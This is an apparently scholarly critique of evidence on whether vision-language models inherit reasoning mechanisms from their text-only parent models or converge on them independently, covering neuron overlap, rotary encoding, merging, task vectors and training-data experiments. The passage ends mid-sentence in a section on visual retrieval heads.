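Reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer doesn't change its output, because the reordering in the first matrix cancels the reordering in the second. A feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons, so it has 18,944 factorial equivalent orderings. Which neuron learns which role depends on the random weights at the start of training, and nothing pushes two runs with different starting weights toward the same order.

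Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, so neuron 812 in the fine-tuned model is usually a slightly altered version of neuron 812 in its parent. Two models fine-tuned from one parent should therefore have many important neurons with the same numbers. Models trained separately could learn exactly the same computations and still show only chance overlap among their feed-forward neurons, because the order of those neurons is arbitrary in each model.

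Cui and colleagues' definition restricts the comparison to neurons with a "one-to-one correspondence in the shared language backbone". That is a sensible way to compare related models, but it presupposes the common ancestry that a test of convergence has to exclude.

### The overlap expected by chance

As with the circuits, some of the 74.5% could be chance overlap, so it needs a matched baseline that takes random sets from the same layers and module types. If the two models have n₁ and n₂ selected neurons in a matrix with N candidates, the expected number in common is

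n₁ × n₂ / N

Adding this up over all layers and module types gives the baseline. Cui and colleagues do not report the per-model counts needed for this sum, but simple assumptions show how much the baseline can vary.

Suppose that every selected neuron was a key channel. The published configuration of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, each with 4 key heads of 128 channels, for a total of 14,336 key channels. Random sets of 5,370 and 5,645 of these channels would have about 2,115 in common and 8,900 in their union, an overlap of about 24%.

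The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. The 13 layers in the last two rows are those before layer 6 and after layer 20, where the study reports clusters of shared neurons.

| Where the selected neurons could be | Number of candidates | Overlap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any query, key, value or feed-forward neuron | about 1.2 million | 0.2% |
| Key and value channels | 28,672 | 11% |
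| Key channels | 14,336 | 24% |
| Key channels, with two thirds of each set in the 13 layers | 14,336 | 29% |
| Key channels in the 13 layers only | 6,656 | 70% |

The last row is an extreme case, because the study found shared key channels in nearly all layers. A figure between 10% and 30% seems more plausible. With a baseline of 24%, the overlap would be about 67% on the chance-corrected measure that Nikankin and colleagues use, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result.

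It is unclear what the study counted. One of its examples is value neuron 2,052 in a Llama 3 model, but *Reviser* gives Llama 3-8B only 1,024 value channels per layer. The number would fit if the study had indexed the value matrix's 4,096 inputs. If it had done the same for keys in Qwen2.5-7B, there would be 3,584 candidates per layer and the baseline would fall to about 3%. But another example, value neuron 2,378 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, has a number too high for either the inputs or the outputs in the published configuration, so at least some of the labels are probably wrong.

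### The pair described as cross-backbone

Cui and colleagues report five pairs of models in all:

| Vision-language model | Text model | Shared neurons | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| Intern2.5-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,645 | 68.3% |
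| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

The study describes the last pair as "cross-backbone" and argues that overlap between models without identical backbones points to universal units. If the two backbones came from separate training runs, this overlap would be the study's most important result.

But the study's description of its experiments lists LLaVA-Next-8B under Llama 3, with DeepSeek-LLaMA3 as its corresponding text model, and the appendix also gives Llama 3 as LLaVA-Next's backbone. *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Llama 3 version of LLaVA-Next and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Cui and colleagues don't call the Idefics3 pair cross-backbone, although it has the same text model and also uses Llama 3. Each of the five pairs stays within one family, either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, so none tests whether separately trained models share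 neurons.

The lower overlap of 48% between the last two models could come from the sizes of the sets rather than a greater distance between the models. In the Idefics3 comparison, 5,069 shared neurons made up 71.5% of the union, so the DeepSeek model's set can contain at most about 7,090. If the study used the same DeepSeek set in the LLaVA-Next comparison, LLaVA-Next's set must contain at least about 8,800. At least 73% of the DeepSeek neurons would then also be in LLaVA-Next's set, compared with at least 71.5% in Idefics3's.

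### Could position encoding line up the channels?

If all the neurons were in feed-forward layers, permutation symmetry would make a high overlap between unrelated models very surprising. But most of the overlap is in key channels, which are an exception.

The reason is rotary position encoding, which many current language models use to represent the distance between tokens. It groups the channels of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a head with d channels, pair j turns by

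θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

radians per token. With 128 channels, the first pair turns by a full radian from one token to the next and the last pair by about 0.0001. The architecture fixes these speeds before training, so a channel's number means something even in models that have no weights in common. Fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring positions, while slow pairs change little over long stretches of text.

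Training appears to use these channels in similar ways across models. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) searched queries and keys for channels whose overall size was more than five times the average for their head. In every model with rotary encoding that they tested, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, these massive values clustered at similar channel numbers across heads, mainly in the slow pairs. They found no such pattern in value vectors, or in models without rotary encoding such as GPT-2 and OPT. Of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as differing only in rotary encoding, only GPT-NeoX had the clusters.

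Massive values in queries and keys could easily affect the neuron counts. A key channel changes the score by the product of a query entry and a key entry, so a channel where both are massive is likely to pass the threshold. The count might then select many of the same channel numbers in two models trained separately. Differences in head order would matter little if most heads had massive values in the same channels. However, even a massive channel leaves the attention unchanged if it adds the same amount to every token's score.

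Massive values alone probably can't produce the 74.5% overlap. No more than 25 of a head's 128 channels can be over five times the average, since 26 would exceed the head's total. Suppose that all the selected neurons in the two Qwen models were key channels, that both sets contained the same 25 in each of the 112 key heads, and that the rest were random. The expected overlap would be about 45%, or 31% with 10 shared channels per head. Subtler regularities in the slow channels could still add to the overlap.

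For LLaVA-Next and DeepSeek-LLaMA3, around 20 aligned channels in each key head would be enough to produce the entire 48% overlap. So even if the two models had independent backbones, this overlap would not have shown that they reason the same way. Counting only feed-forward neurons and value channels would avoid this problem, because rotary encoding does not determine their numbering. Another option is to measure key channels in two models of the same shape, after checking that their backbones are independent.

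### Removing the shared neurons

The ablation experiments seem to show that the shared neurons are essential. When Cui and colleagues set the weights of these neurons to zero in three vision-language models, every score fell to exactly 0. As a control, they removed an equal number of random neurons from the same layers and module types. The table gives some results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Original score | Shared neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
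| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista (visual mathematics, with written reasoning) | 48.8 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions) | 54.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 50.3 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| POPE (yes/no questions about objects in images) | 86.2 | 0.0 | 75.9 |

The control is good in some respects. It matches the number and location of the neurons, so the collapse can't simply result from removing too many neurons or damaging a sensitive layer.

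But the scores of zero suggest that the model stopped producing usable answers. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in a photograph. They require very little reasoning, so a model that had lost only its ability to reason should still get some of them right, or at least guess. Even a model that always chose the same letter would usually get some multiple-choice questions right. Removing the neurons most likely destroyed the model's ability to generate text.

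Jin and colleagues replaced massive values only while the model read the prompt, because replacing them during generation as well would have damaged its basic language abilities. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.6% to 16.1%, while its accuracy on factual questions about cities fell only from 97.7% to 81.5%. Replacing the smallest values instead left both almost unchanged. If the shared set contains many of the channels that carry massive values, removing them permanently could easily break a model.

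The shared neurons were also selected because removing any one of them has a large effect, which is not true of most neurons in the random control. Removing thousands of them together should therefore do more damage than removing thousands of random ones. A better control would remove neurons that have equally large effects on text unrelated to mathematics. Reporting how well the model predicts ordinary sentences after each ablation would also help.

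The most favorable reading of the study is that visual training did not replace the mechanisms the model inherited from text training. The overlap in the Qwen pair is probably well above chance, and the model cannot work without the shared neurons. These findings are useful evidence of inheritance and could help developers transfer skills between related models.

### Neurons that recur across separate training runs

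To find out how often separately trained models develop the same neurons, researchers have to match neurons by what they do. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They chose these conditions to make similarity as likely as possible.

They ran all five on 100 million tokens and recorded when each feed-forward neuron was active. For each neuron in one model, they searched every layer of another model for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the second model's neurons within each layer. This baseline shows how high the correlation would be if individual neurons had no special status.

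Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, had an average correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline. In the small version, 4.16% of neurons did. The neurons that recurred were often easy to interpret, such as ones that respond to a single letter or to a comma just before the current token.

The percentage depends on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five small GPT-2 models at several points in training. At the last point, 5.7% of neurons passed the same threshold of 0.5, but 11.3% passed 0.4 and 2.4% passed 0.6. They also report that disabling the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while disabling all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the others made up about 94% of the neurons. If it holds up, separately trained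 models could share a larger proportion of their most important neurons than of their neurons overall.

These percentages are not directly comparable with 74.5%, because Cui and colleagues compare lists of influential neurons, most of them key channels, while the GPT-2 studies look for partners for every feed-forward neuron. Still, if 1–6% of neurons have a close counterpart when only the random starting weights differ, common descent explains much more easily than convergence why three quarters of the listed neurons have the same index numbers in two models.

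A low count doesn't rule out convergence either. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but used different individual neurons to span them. Two models could therefore represent the same information and carry out the same steps without any neurons that match one to one. Counting shared neurons can miss this similarity even when each neuron is paired with its best match in the other model, regardless of how the neurons are numbered.

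### Why merging works

Cui and colleagues also use the shared neurons to improve vision-language models. They subtract the vision-language model's weights from the text model's, keep only the r strongest patterns in the difference, and add a fraction β of the result to the vision-language model. A mask M limits the change to the shared neurons:

W_new = W_VL + β × M[(W_text − W_VL)ᵣ]

This requires no further training. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 48.8 to 53.3 on MathVista and from 11.6% to 17.9% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 52.5% to 75.1% on ScienceQA. Other gains were much smaller. LLaVA-Next-8B improved by less than a point on MathVista and not at all on MMMU-Pro. Intern2.5-VL-4B rose from exactly 0 to 18.6% on MMMU-Pro, which may mean that the original model gave answers in a format the scoring did not accept.

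These results don't show that the shared neurons were the right ones to change. Testing that would require applying the same update to an equally large random set of key channels, but the study compares merging formulas instead. A simple linear merge did slightly better on one MathVista score (44.1 against 42.1) but worse on MMMU. The mathematical argument for restricting the update to shared neurons assumes that the directions that matter most for reducing the error already lie mainly among them.

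Successful merging is better evidence of common ancestry. Networks A and B from the earlier example both return x, but if we average their weights, all the input and output weights cancel and the merged network returns 0 for every input. To merge two separately trained models, we would first have to work out which neurons correspond and reorder them. Models with a common ancestor don't need this step because their corresponding neurons are already in the same positions.

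Chen and colleagues state this assumption directly, writing that merging relies on models "fine-tuned from a shared initialization". They simply took a weighted average of the language weights, without restricting it to any set of neurons:

W_new = λW_VL + (1 − λ)W_reason

With λ set to 0.9, they merged the Llama 3 version of LLaVA-Next with several text models trained for reasoning. Dart-Prop, a mathematics model and the best of these on average, raised the score on MathVista's mathematics questions from 25.4 to 28.9, while merging with the DeepSeek model instead raised it to 27.0. The weights of the two models that Cui and colleagues describe as cross-backbone therefore seem compatible without any reordering.

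A mixture this uneven is a weaker test than an equal one, because the smaller share may do little harm even if the neurons don't match. In the toy example, taking 90% of A and 10% of B gives a network that returns 0.64x, which is wrong but still recognisable. The appendix of Chen and colleagues lists a Llama 3 checkpoint for one merge with Idefics2, a model based on Mistral, though this may be a typing error. That merge left most scores within about a point of the original. The improvement in mathematics is more informative than the lack of damage, because weights with unrelated neuron numbering would act mostly like noise.

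Chen and colleagues also replaced LLaVA-Next's attention and feed-forward weights with Llama's, one layer at a time. This lowered performance on general visual questions, especially when they replaced early layers, but improved it on mathematical ones. A layer from a separately trained model would be unlikely to work in another network.

The merging results give less support to the idea that the transferred skill is independent of modality. On MathVerse, a test that presents the same mathematics problems with varying amounts of text, Dart-Prop raised the score from 25.9 to 30.7 when most of the information was in the text, but only from 16.0 to 17.4 when the whole question was inside the image. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble reading the image, so better reasoning would not help much. Another possible explanation is that the added mathematical ability works best on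 text, the kind of input it was learned from.

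## Whether the mechanism was already in the text model

Merging adds more text-trained weights to a finished vision-language model. A before-and-after control tests for inheritance more directly. Researchers find a mechanism in the text-only checkpoint, look for it again in the vision-language model built from that checkpoint, and test whether the model also uses it on images.

Suppose the mechanism is a circuit that counts how many words in a list name trees. The control can come out in several ways:

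| Text-only parent | Vision-language model | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the circuit | Uses the same circuit for lists and pictures | Images reuse an inherited mechanism |
| Has the circuit | Uses it for lists but not for pictures | The mechanism survived, but images do not use it |
| Lacks the circuit | Uses one circuit for lists and pictures | The model learned the mechanism after leaving the text-only stage |
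| Has the circuit | Uses a changed version for lists and pictures | Later training altered an inherited mechanism |

If a model processes images with a circuit that its parent text model already had, inheritance is enough to explain the overlap between images and text. A network trained only on images might still develop the same circuit, but the overlap in this model is not evidence that it would.

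If the parent lacks the circuit, the model can't have inherited it ready-made. That still wouldn't show convergence, because a single network learned the circuit from data that combined images with text, and may have built it from inherited parts. The images may not have been responsible either, since visual instruction data contains many written questions and answers, which could teach a text skill by themselves. Researchers could check this by training a copy of the parent on the same data without the images.

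An altered circuit is harder to interpret because any further training changes the weights. The useful comparison is again with a copy of the parent text model trained for equally long on text alone. If the copy's circuit changes just as much, the images probably did not cause the change.

### Task vectors from a model that never saw an image

The clearest use of this control so far is in the task-vector study of Luo and colleagues. They built six tasks in which the model has to infer from examples what to do with a new item:

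- **Capital.** Given a country's name or flag, name its capital.
- **Currency.** Given a country's name or flag, name its currency.
- **Scientific name.** Given an animal's name or picture, give the species in Latin.
- **Young.** Given an animal's name or picture, give the word for its baby.
- **Colour.** Given the name or a picture of a fruit or vegetable, give its usual colour.
- **Flavour.** Given the name or a picture of a fruit or vegetable, describe its taste.

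Each task vector was recorded at the token just before the answer in a prompt with five written examples, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens". It was then inserted at the same layer and the corresponding position in a prompt that contained only a picture. The layer was chosen for each model using 30 validation items per task, and testing used 100 others. An answer counted as correct only if its first token exactly matched the label.

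The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The picture alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Five written examples, then the picture | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The picture, with a task vector from written examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
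| Five picture examples, then the picture | not tested | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| The picture, with a task vector from picture examples | not tested | 0.20 | 0.31 |

A single vector derived from written examples worked better than putting the examples in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated part of the input. On three kinds of question from VQAv2, such as the colour of a man's shirt, Idefics2 scored 0.69 with a vector from written descriptions and 0.63 with the descriptions in the prompt. Written examples also gave better vectors than pictures did, perhaps because a model that learns from pictures must first recognise what each one shows.

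All of this happens within one model. Luo and colleagues then compared two vision-language models with their text-only parents, LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna and Idefics2 with Mistral. They computed task vectors from written examples in each parent and inserted them into its descendant while the descendant processed images. They could not do this for Mantis-Fuyu, which has no text-only parent because its transformer learned from images and text from the start.

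| Task | Most common answer | Vector from LLaVA, picture in LLaVA | Vector from Vicuna, picture in LLaVA | Vector from Idefics2, picture in Idefics2 | Vector from Mistral, picture in Idefics2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Currency | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Scientific name | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Young | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
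| Colour | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flavour | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On average, the parents' vectors worked at least as well as the models' own. Vicuna's advantage comes almost entirely from the young and flavour tasks, where LLaVA's own vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer, and Mistral's comes from the currencies task. So visual training doesn't seem to have made the parents' vectors any less usable, though they aren't better in general.

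The vectors themselves were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Vicuna and LLaVA and 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. If we rescale these so that 0.58 becomes 0 and identical vectors still score 1, the similarities are about 0.88 and 0.74.

### Why the transfer points to inheritance

Vicuna was never trained on images, so its task vectors cannot have come from visual training. When one of these vectors makes LLaVA name the capital of the country whose flag it is shown, the model must be using a representation of "name the capital" that existed before LLaVA was trained on images.

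The transfer also requires both models to use the same coordinates. The neurons in a feed-forward layer can come in any order, and the vectors that pass between layers have a similar freedom. Let h be one of these vectors and W the weights of a component that reads it. Suppose we rotate every such vector by a matrix R, and adjust the component's weights to WRᵀ. Then

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. If we also rotate the output of every component that writes to these vectors, the whole model behaves exactly as before. (In models like Vicuna and Mistral, we would first have to fold the scaling factors of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights.) A task vector t in the original model is Rt in the rotated one. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the cosine similarity between t and Rt would be close to 0, and inserting t into the rotated model would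 be unlikely to trigger the task.

Two separately trained models could therefore represent "name the capital" in equivalent ways and still need a translation to use each other's vectors. Vicuna's vectors work in LLaVA without one because LLaVA's weights started as Vicuna's. Even the 0.58 for mismatched tasks probably reflects this shared origin, as well as the fact that all the vectors come from the same position in the same prompt format.

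Luo and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can reuse functions that their base language models learned from text alone. This seems right, but it covers only part of how the model answers. Vicuna, LLaVA's text-only base model, supplied the task, but LLaVA also had to recognise the flag, which it could not have learned from Vicuna.

Inserting a vector shows that the model can use an inherited representation on an image, but not that it normally does. LLaVA scored only 0.18 when it had to get the task from written examples in its own prompt. The evidence that pictures lead to the same representation by themselves comes from Idefics2. When Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to its task vectors, the top word was the same for written and picture examples in three tasks: "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for scientific names. The picture vectors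 were noisier, and their top words for flavour included "yes", "none" and "anger".

They also ran the transfer in the opposite direction. In Idefics2, vectors from picture examples scored 0.42 on written queries, compared with 0.65 for vectors from written examples. They did not insert the picture vectors into Mistral, the text-only model from which Idefics2 descends. If Mistral could then carry out a task that Idefics2 had inferred from pictures, this would show much more directly that the images had activated an inherited mechanism.

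Mantis-Fuyu is hard to explain by inheritance alone, because it had no text-only parent and its vectors also transferred from text to pictures, with an accuracy of 0.31. Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for why the representations are shared. They mention two possibilities from earlier work, that language and perception have a similar structure or that larger models and datasets make representations more similar. Training one set of weights on both text and pictures could also be enough by itself.

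### A surviving mechanism that the model stops using

The similarity of 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2 allows for some change, and other work on Idefics2 suggests which kind matters. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) compares the model before and after instruction tuning as it processes a series of captioned example images. The untuned version spread its attention over the example captions in its middle and final layers. The tuned version appeared to ignore the middle of the prompt after the first layer, and it was worse at learning from examples.

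Both versions can already process images, so comparing them does not show whether the mechanism was already in Mistral. It does show how a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The tuned model may still have everything it needs to turn examples into a task vector, but use it less because it attends less to the examples. A researcher who checked only for the components would conclude that the mechanism was preserved, while one who measured only accuracy might conclude that it was lost. Patching distinguishes these cases because it supplies the task vector directly.

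### Frozen text models as image classifiers

Before LLaVA, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a text model works on other kinds of data in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and trained only new input and output layers, the position embeddings and the scaling parameters of the normalisation layers. The trained parts made up about 0.086% of the weights in the 12-layer version. One part of an image could influence another only through the frozen attention layers.

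Lu and colleagues tested this model on seven tasks, including remembering strings of bits, classifying images and predicting how proteins fold. It matched or came close to transformers trained entirely on the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 36-layer frozen model reached 72.1%, against 70.3% for a 3-layer model trained from scratch. They took these results as evidence that language models learn computations that do not depend on the type of data.

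Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that the comparison depended on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly all their tasks, just below the point where the performance of fully trained transformers collapsed. Frozen models tolerated that rate better. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best rate for each model on separate validation data, and averaged over three random seeds. They also fixed an error that had cut off the longer problems in ListOps, a task about nested operations on lists of digits.

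| Model | ListOps (%) | MNIST, handwritten digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel per token (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained weights, all trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With a suitable learning rate, training the whole network beat freezing it on every task, usually by a wide margin. This contradicts the claim that frozen text models perform as well as fully trained ones.

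The results support a weaker claim, that something in weights learned from text is useful for images even when the task involves no language. Frozen text-trained weights beat frozen random weights on all four tasks, and text training still helped on the pixel version of CIFAR-10 when all the weights could change.

The mechanism need not be specific to language. Lu and colleagues also froze a transformer trained only to remember strings of bits. It nearly matched GPT-2 on MNIST (97.8% against 98.0%) but was well behind on CIFAR-10 (62.6% against 68.2%). A transformer with random weights, given the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's, scored 97.2% on MNIST but only 56.5% on CIFAR-10.

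The random-weight rows matter most for vision-language models. A frozen transformer with random weights classified 61.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. So when a frozen text backbone performs well on images, some of that performance may come from the architecture and the newly trained layers around it. To show that the model reuses what it learned from text, researchers need to compare it with a random backbone or intervene on it, for example by transferring task vectors from Vicuna, which a random network could not have supplied.

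### Changing what the parent read

If vision-language models inherit their reasoning from text, changing the training text should change how well they reason about images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested this by training their own language models from scratch. The models ranged from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and most experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens. The study took more than 100 experiments and 500,000 GPU-hours.

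The researchers turned each language model into a vision-language model in the usual two stages, with a million captioned images for alignment and 3.5 million examples for instruction tuning, of which about 1.5 million had no image. They tested the results on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

- **General** questions about what an image shows.
- **Knowledge** questions, which often require science or mathematics.
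- **OCR and chart** questions, which require the model to read text and data in an image.
- **Vision-centric** questions about counting, depth and spatial relations.

In one set of experiments, they trained 16 models, each on a single source of text such as code, literature or web pages. In another, they used a language model to label passages as reasoning (code, mathematics or science) or as descriptions of the visual world, then varied the share of each kind from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of text constant.

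Visual performance kept improving as the share of reasoning text rose to 75%. A small amount of visual description also helped, but adding more soon made little difference. The best of 30 mixtures had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Han and colleagues conclude that text training gives a model two separable "visual priors", or abilities that make visual tasks easier to learn later. The reasoning prior comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. The perception prior comes from varied text such as web pages, and depends more on the vision encoder and on later visual training.

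The split rests partly on correlations across 105 of the 3-billion-parameter models. Scores on general questions correlated with scores on OCR and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with scores on vision-centric ones (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were very weak or slightly negative. A rank correlation of 0.37 means that one score's ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other's, so tests that supposedly measure the same prior mostly varied independently. Han and colleagues describe the groups as loosely coupled.

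The results across vision encoders are more persuasive. The researchers usually used MetaCLIP, which was trained with captions, but they repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without captions. With all three encoders, training the backbone on more reasoning text improved scores on the reasoning-heavy tasks. The trends for perception differed from one encoder to another. Language in the encoder can't explain the improvement with DINOv2 and MAE, so it most likely came from the backbone.

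### How large the effect is

To see whether the findings held at a larger scale, Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks, with about 33% reasoning text. The other used a "balanced" mixture with 52% reasoning text and less visual description (15% instead of 22%). They also tried a "blind" stage, in which they trained the model to answer visual questions without the images before training it normally with them.

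| Benchmark group | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Gain from the balanced mixture | Gain from adding the blind stage to the language mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 | +1.24 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 | +1.95 |
| OCR and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 | −0.72 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 37.32 | 38.64 | +1.32 | +0.88 |

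The balanced model did better in every group. Under the theory of two priors, extra reasoning text should mainly have improved scores on knowledge and vision-centric questions, but those rose by less than a point, while scores in the groups that Han and colleagues associate with perception rose by more than two points. The balanced model was also better at language, with a perplexity of 7.49 against 8.72 (lower is better), so it may simply have been a better model overall.

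It is also hard to tell how much of the effect is noise. All the experiments used one random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary between training runs. The 30 mixtures in the search for the best proportions all scored between 30.7 and 32.7, and neighbouring mixtures often differed by only a few tenths of a point.

The blind stage, in which the model practiced without images, raised the overall score two thirds as much as the better text mixture did, and it helped most on knowledge questions. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts, since a model can sometimes work out the answer from the question alone. Models that seem to apply text reasoning to images on these benchmarks may therefore sometimes be reasoning only from the text of the question.

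Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. Even the best model's explanations were mostly judged unsound, but the proportion judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5% as the share of code in the training text went from 0% to 100%. The average length of the explanations also rose, from about 8 words to 53. They see this as support for a form of reasoning that does not depend on modality, though they acknowledge that code may also teach a longer, more structured style.

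Han and colleagues present their findings as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but most of their evidence doesn't bear on it, because the same weights processed the code and the images. Their study adds to the work on task vectors by intervening at an earlier point. Luo and colleagues show that a particular representation passes from the parent text model to its descendant. Han and colleagues show that the parent's training data affects what the descendant can do with images, though they don't identify the mechanism.

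### Training on text after the model can see

Text-only training can improve visual reasoning even after a model has finished its vision-language training. In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without images. They first fine-tuned it on 114,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems in mathematics, coding and science. They then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions, rewarding the model for correct final answers.

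The resulting model, X-Reasoner, did better than the original model on visual tests. To check whether it had only become better at guessing from the text, the researchers removed the questions that either model could consistently answer without the images, then compared the models again on the rest.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | X-Reasoner (%) | Gain on all questions | Gain without text-solvable questions |
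| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU | 53.0 | 56.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7 | 43.0 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| MathVista | 62.8 | 69.0 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| MathVision | 25.0 | 29.6 | +4.6 | +3.2 |

The gains shrank, by more than half on MathVista, but text training still improved the model's answers to questions that need the image. On these tests, X-Reasoner also matched or beat most models of similar size that had trained on visual reasoning problems.

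Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the core structure of reasoning from text alone. But in their experiments, the kind of training used for X-Reasoner also increased the average response from 122 words to 977. A model that writes this much can describe the relevant parts of a chart in words and then reason about the description. In one example, X-Reasoner goes through the values of all the bars in a plot before it answers. After that, it is reasoning largely about text, so it is not surprising that practice with text improves its reasoning.

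Longer responses do not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on written medical questions instead, the MathVision score rose from 24.7% to 26.2%, while responses stayed at an average of 293 words. Training on mathematics questions raised the score further, to 28.1%, and nearly doubled the response length.

Researchers could test whether text training changes how the model processes the image itself by making both versions answer immediately, without written reasoning. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on questions and final answers with no worked solutions. This raised its score for immediate answers on MMMU-Pro from 34.6% to 36.0%. On text, the same training made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but raised the score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, by 2.8 points. So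 some of the visual improvement may not depend on written reasoning, although a gain of 1.4 points could also be noise.

All these experiments use one family of models at one size, and the text training and visual tests share a backbone. As with the results of Han and colleagues, inheritance from that backbone could explain the improvement without any convergence.

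## Comparing models built on different language backbones

X-Reasoner and the model it came from have the same backbone, so comparing them can't show what a separately trained backbone would do. Another control is to look for the same mechanism in vision-language models built on several backbones. If it appears in all of them, descent from a single text model can't explain it. But the number of models in such a study is a poor measure of its evidence, because many vision-language models descend from the same few text models.

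### How many independent cases there are

Suppose researchers find a mechanism in twelve vision-language models, four on each of three backbones. If the mechanism came with the backbone, the four models in each group were always likely to agree, and testing the fourth adds little to testing the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect. For n models in groups of m, where r is the correlation between the results of models in the same group, the effective number of independent models is

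n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If m results each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/m. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, so the m results carry only as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones.

With a correlation of 0.9, the twelve models provide as much evidence as 12/3.7, or about 3.2, independent models. Having a hundred models on each of the three backbones would raise this number only to 3.3, while adding one model on a fourth, unrelated backbone would raise it by one.

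Researchers rarely know r, and its value depends on what they measure. Among models with the same backbone, benchmark scores may vary a lot with visual training, while the location of an inherited mechanism may hardly vary. The formula also assumes that models in different groups are independent, which needs checking.

### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, studied eleven vision-language models built on eight language backbones. They looked for visual retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that find the part of an image a phrase refers to. In their task, the model receives a photograph and a description of one object in it, and must write the coordinates of a box around that object. An answer is correct if the intersection over union of its box and the true box is at least 0.5.

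While the model writes the coordinates, each head distributes its attention over the earlier tokens. Let α(t, j) be the attention from answer token t to image token j. For one photograph, the head's score is

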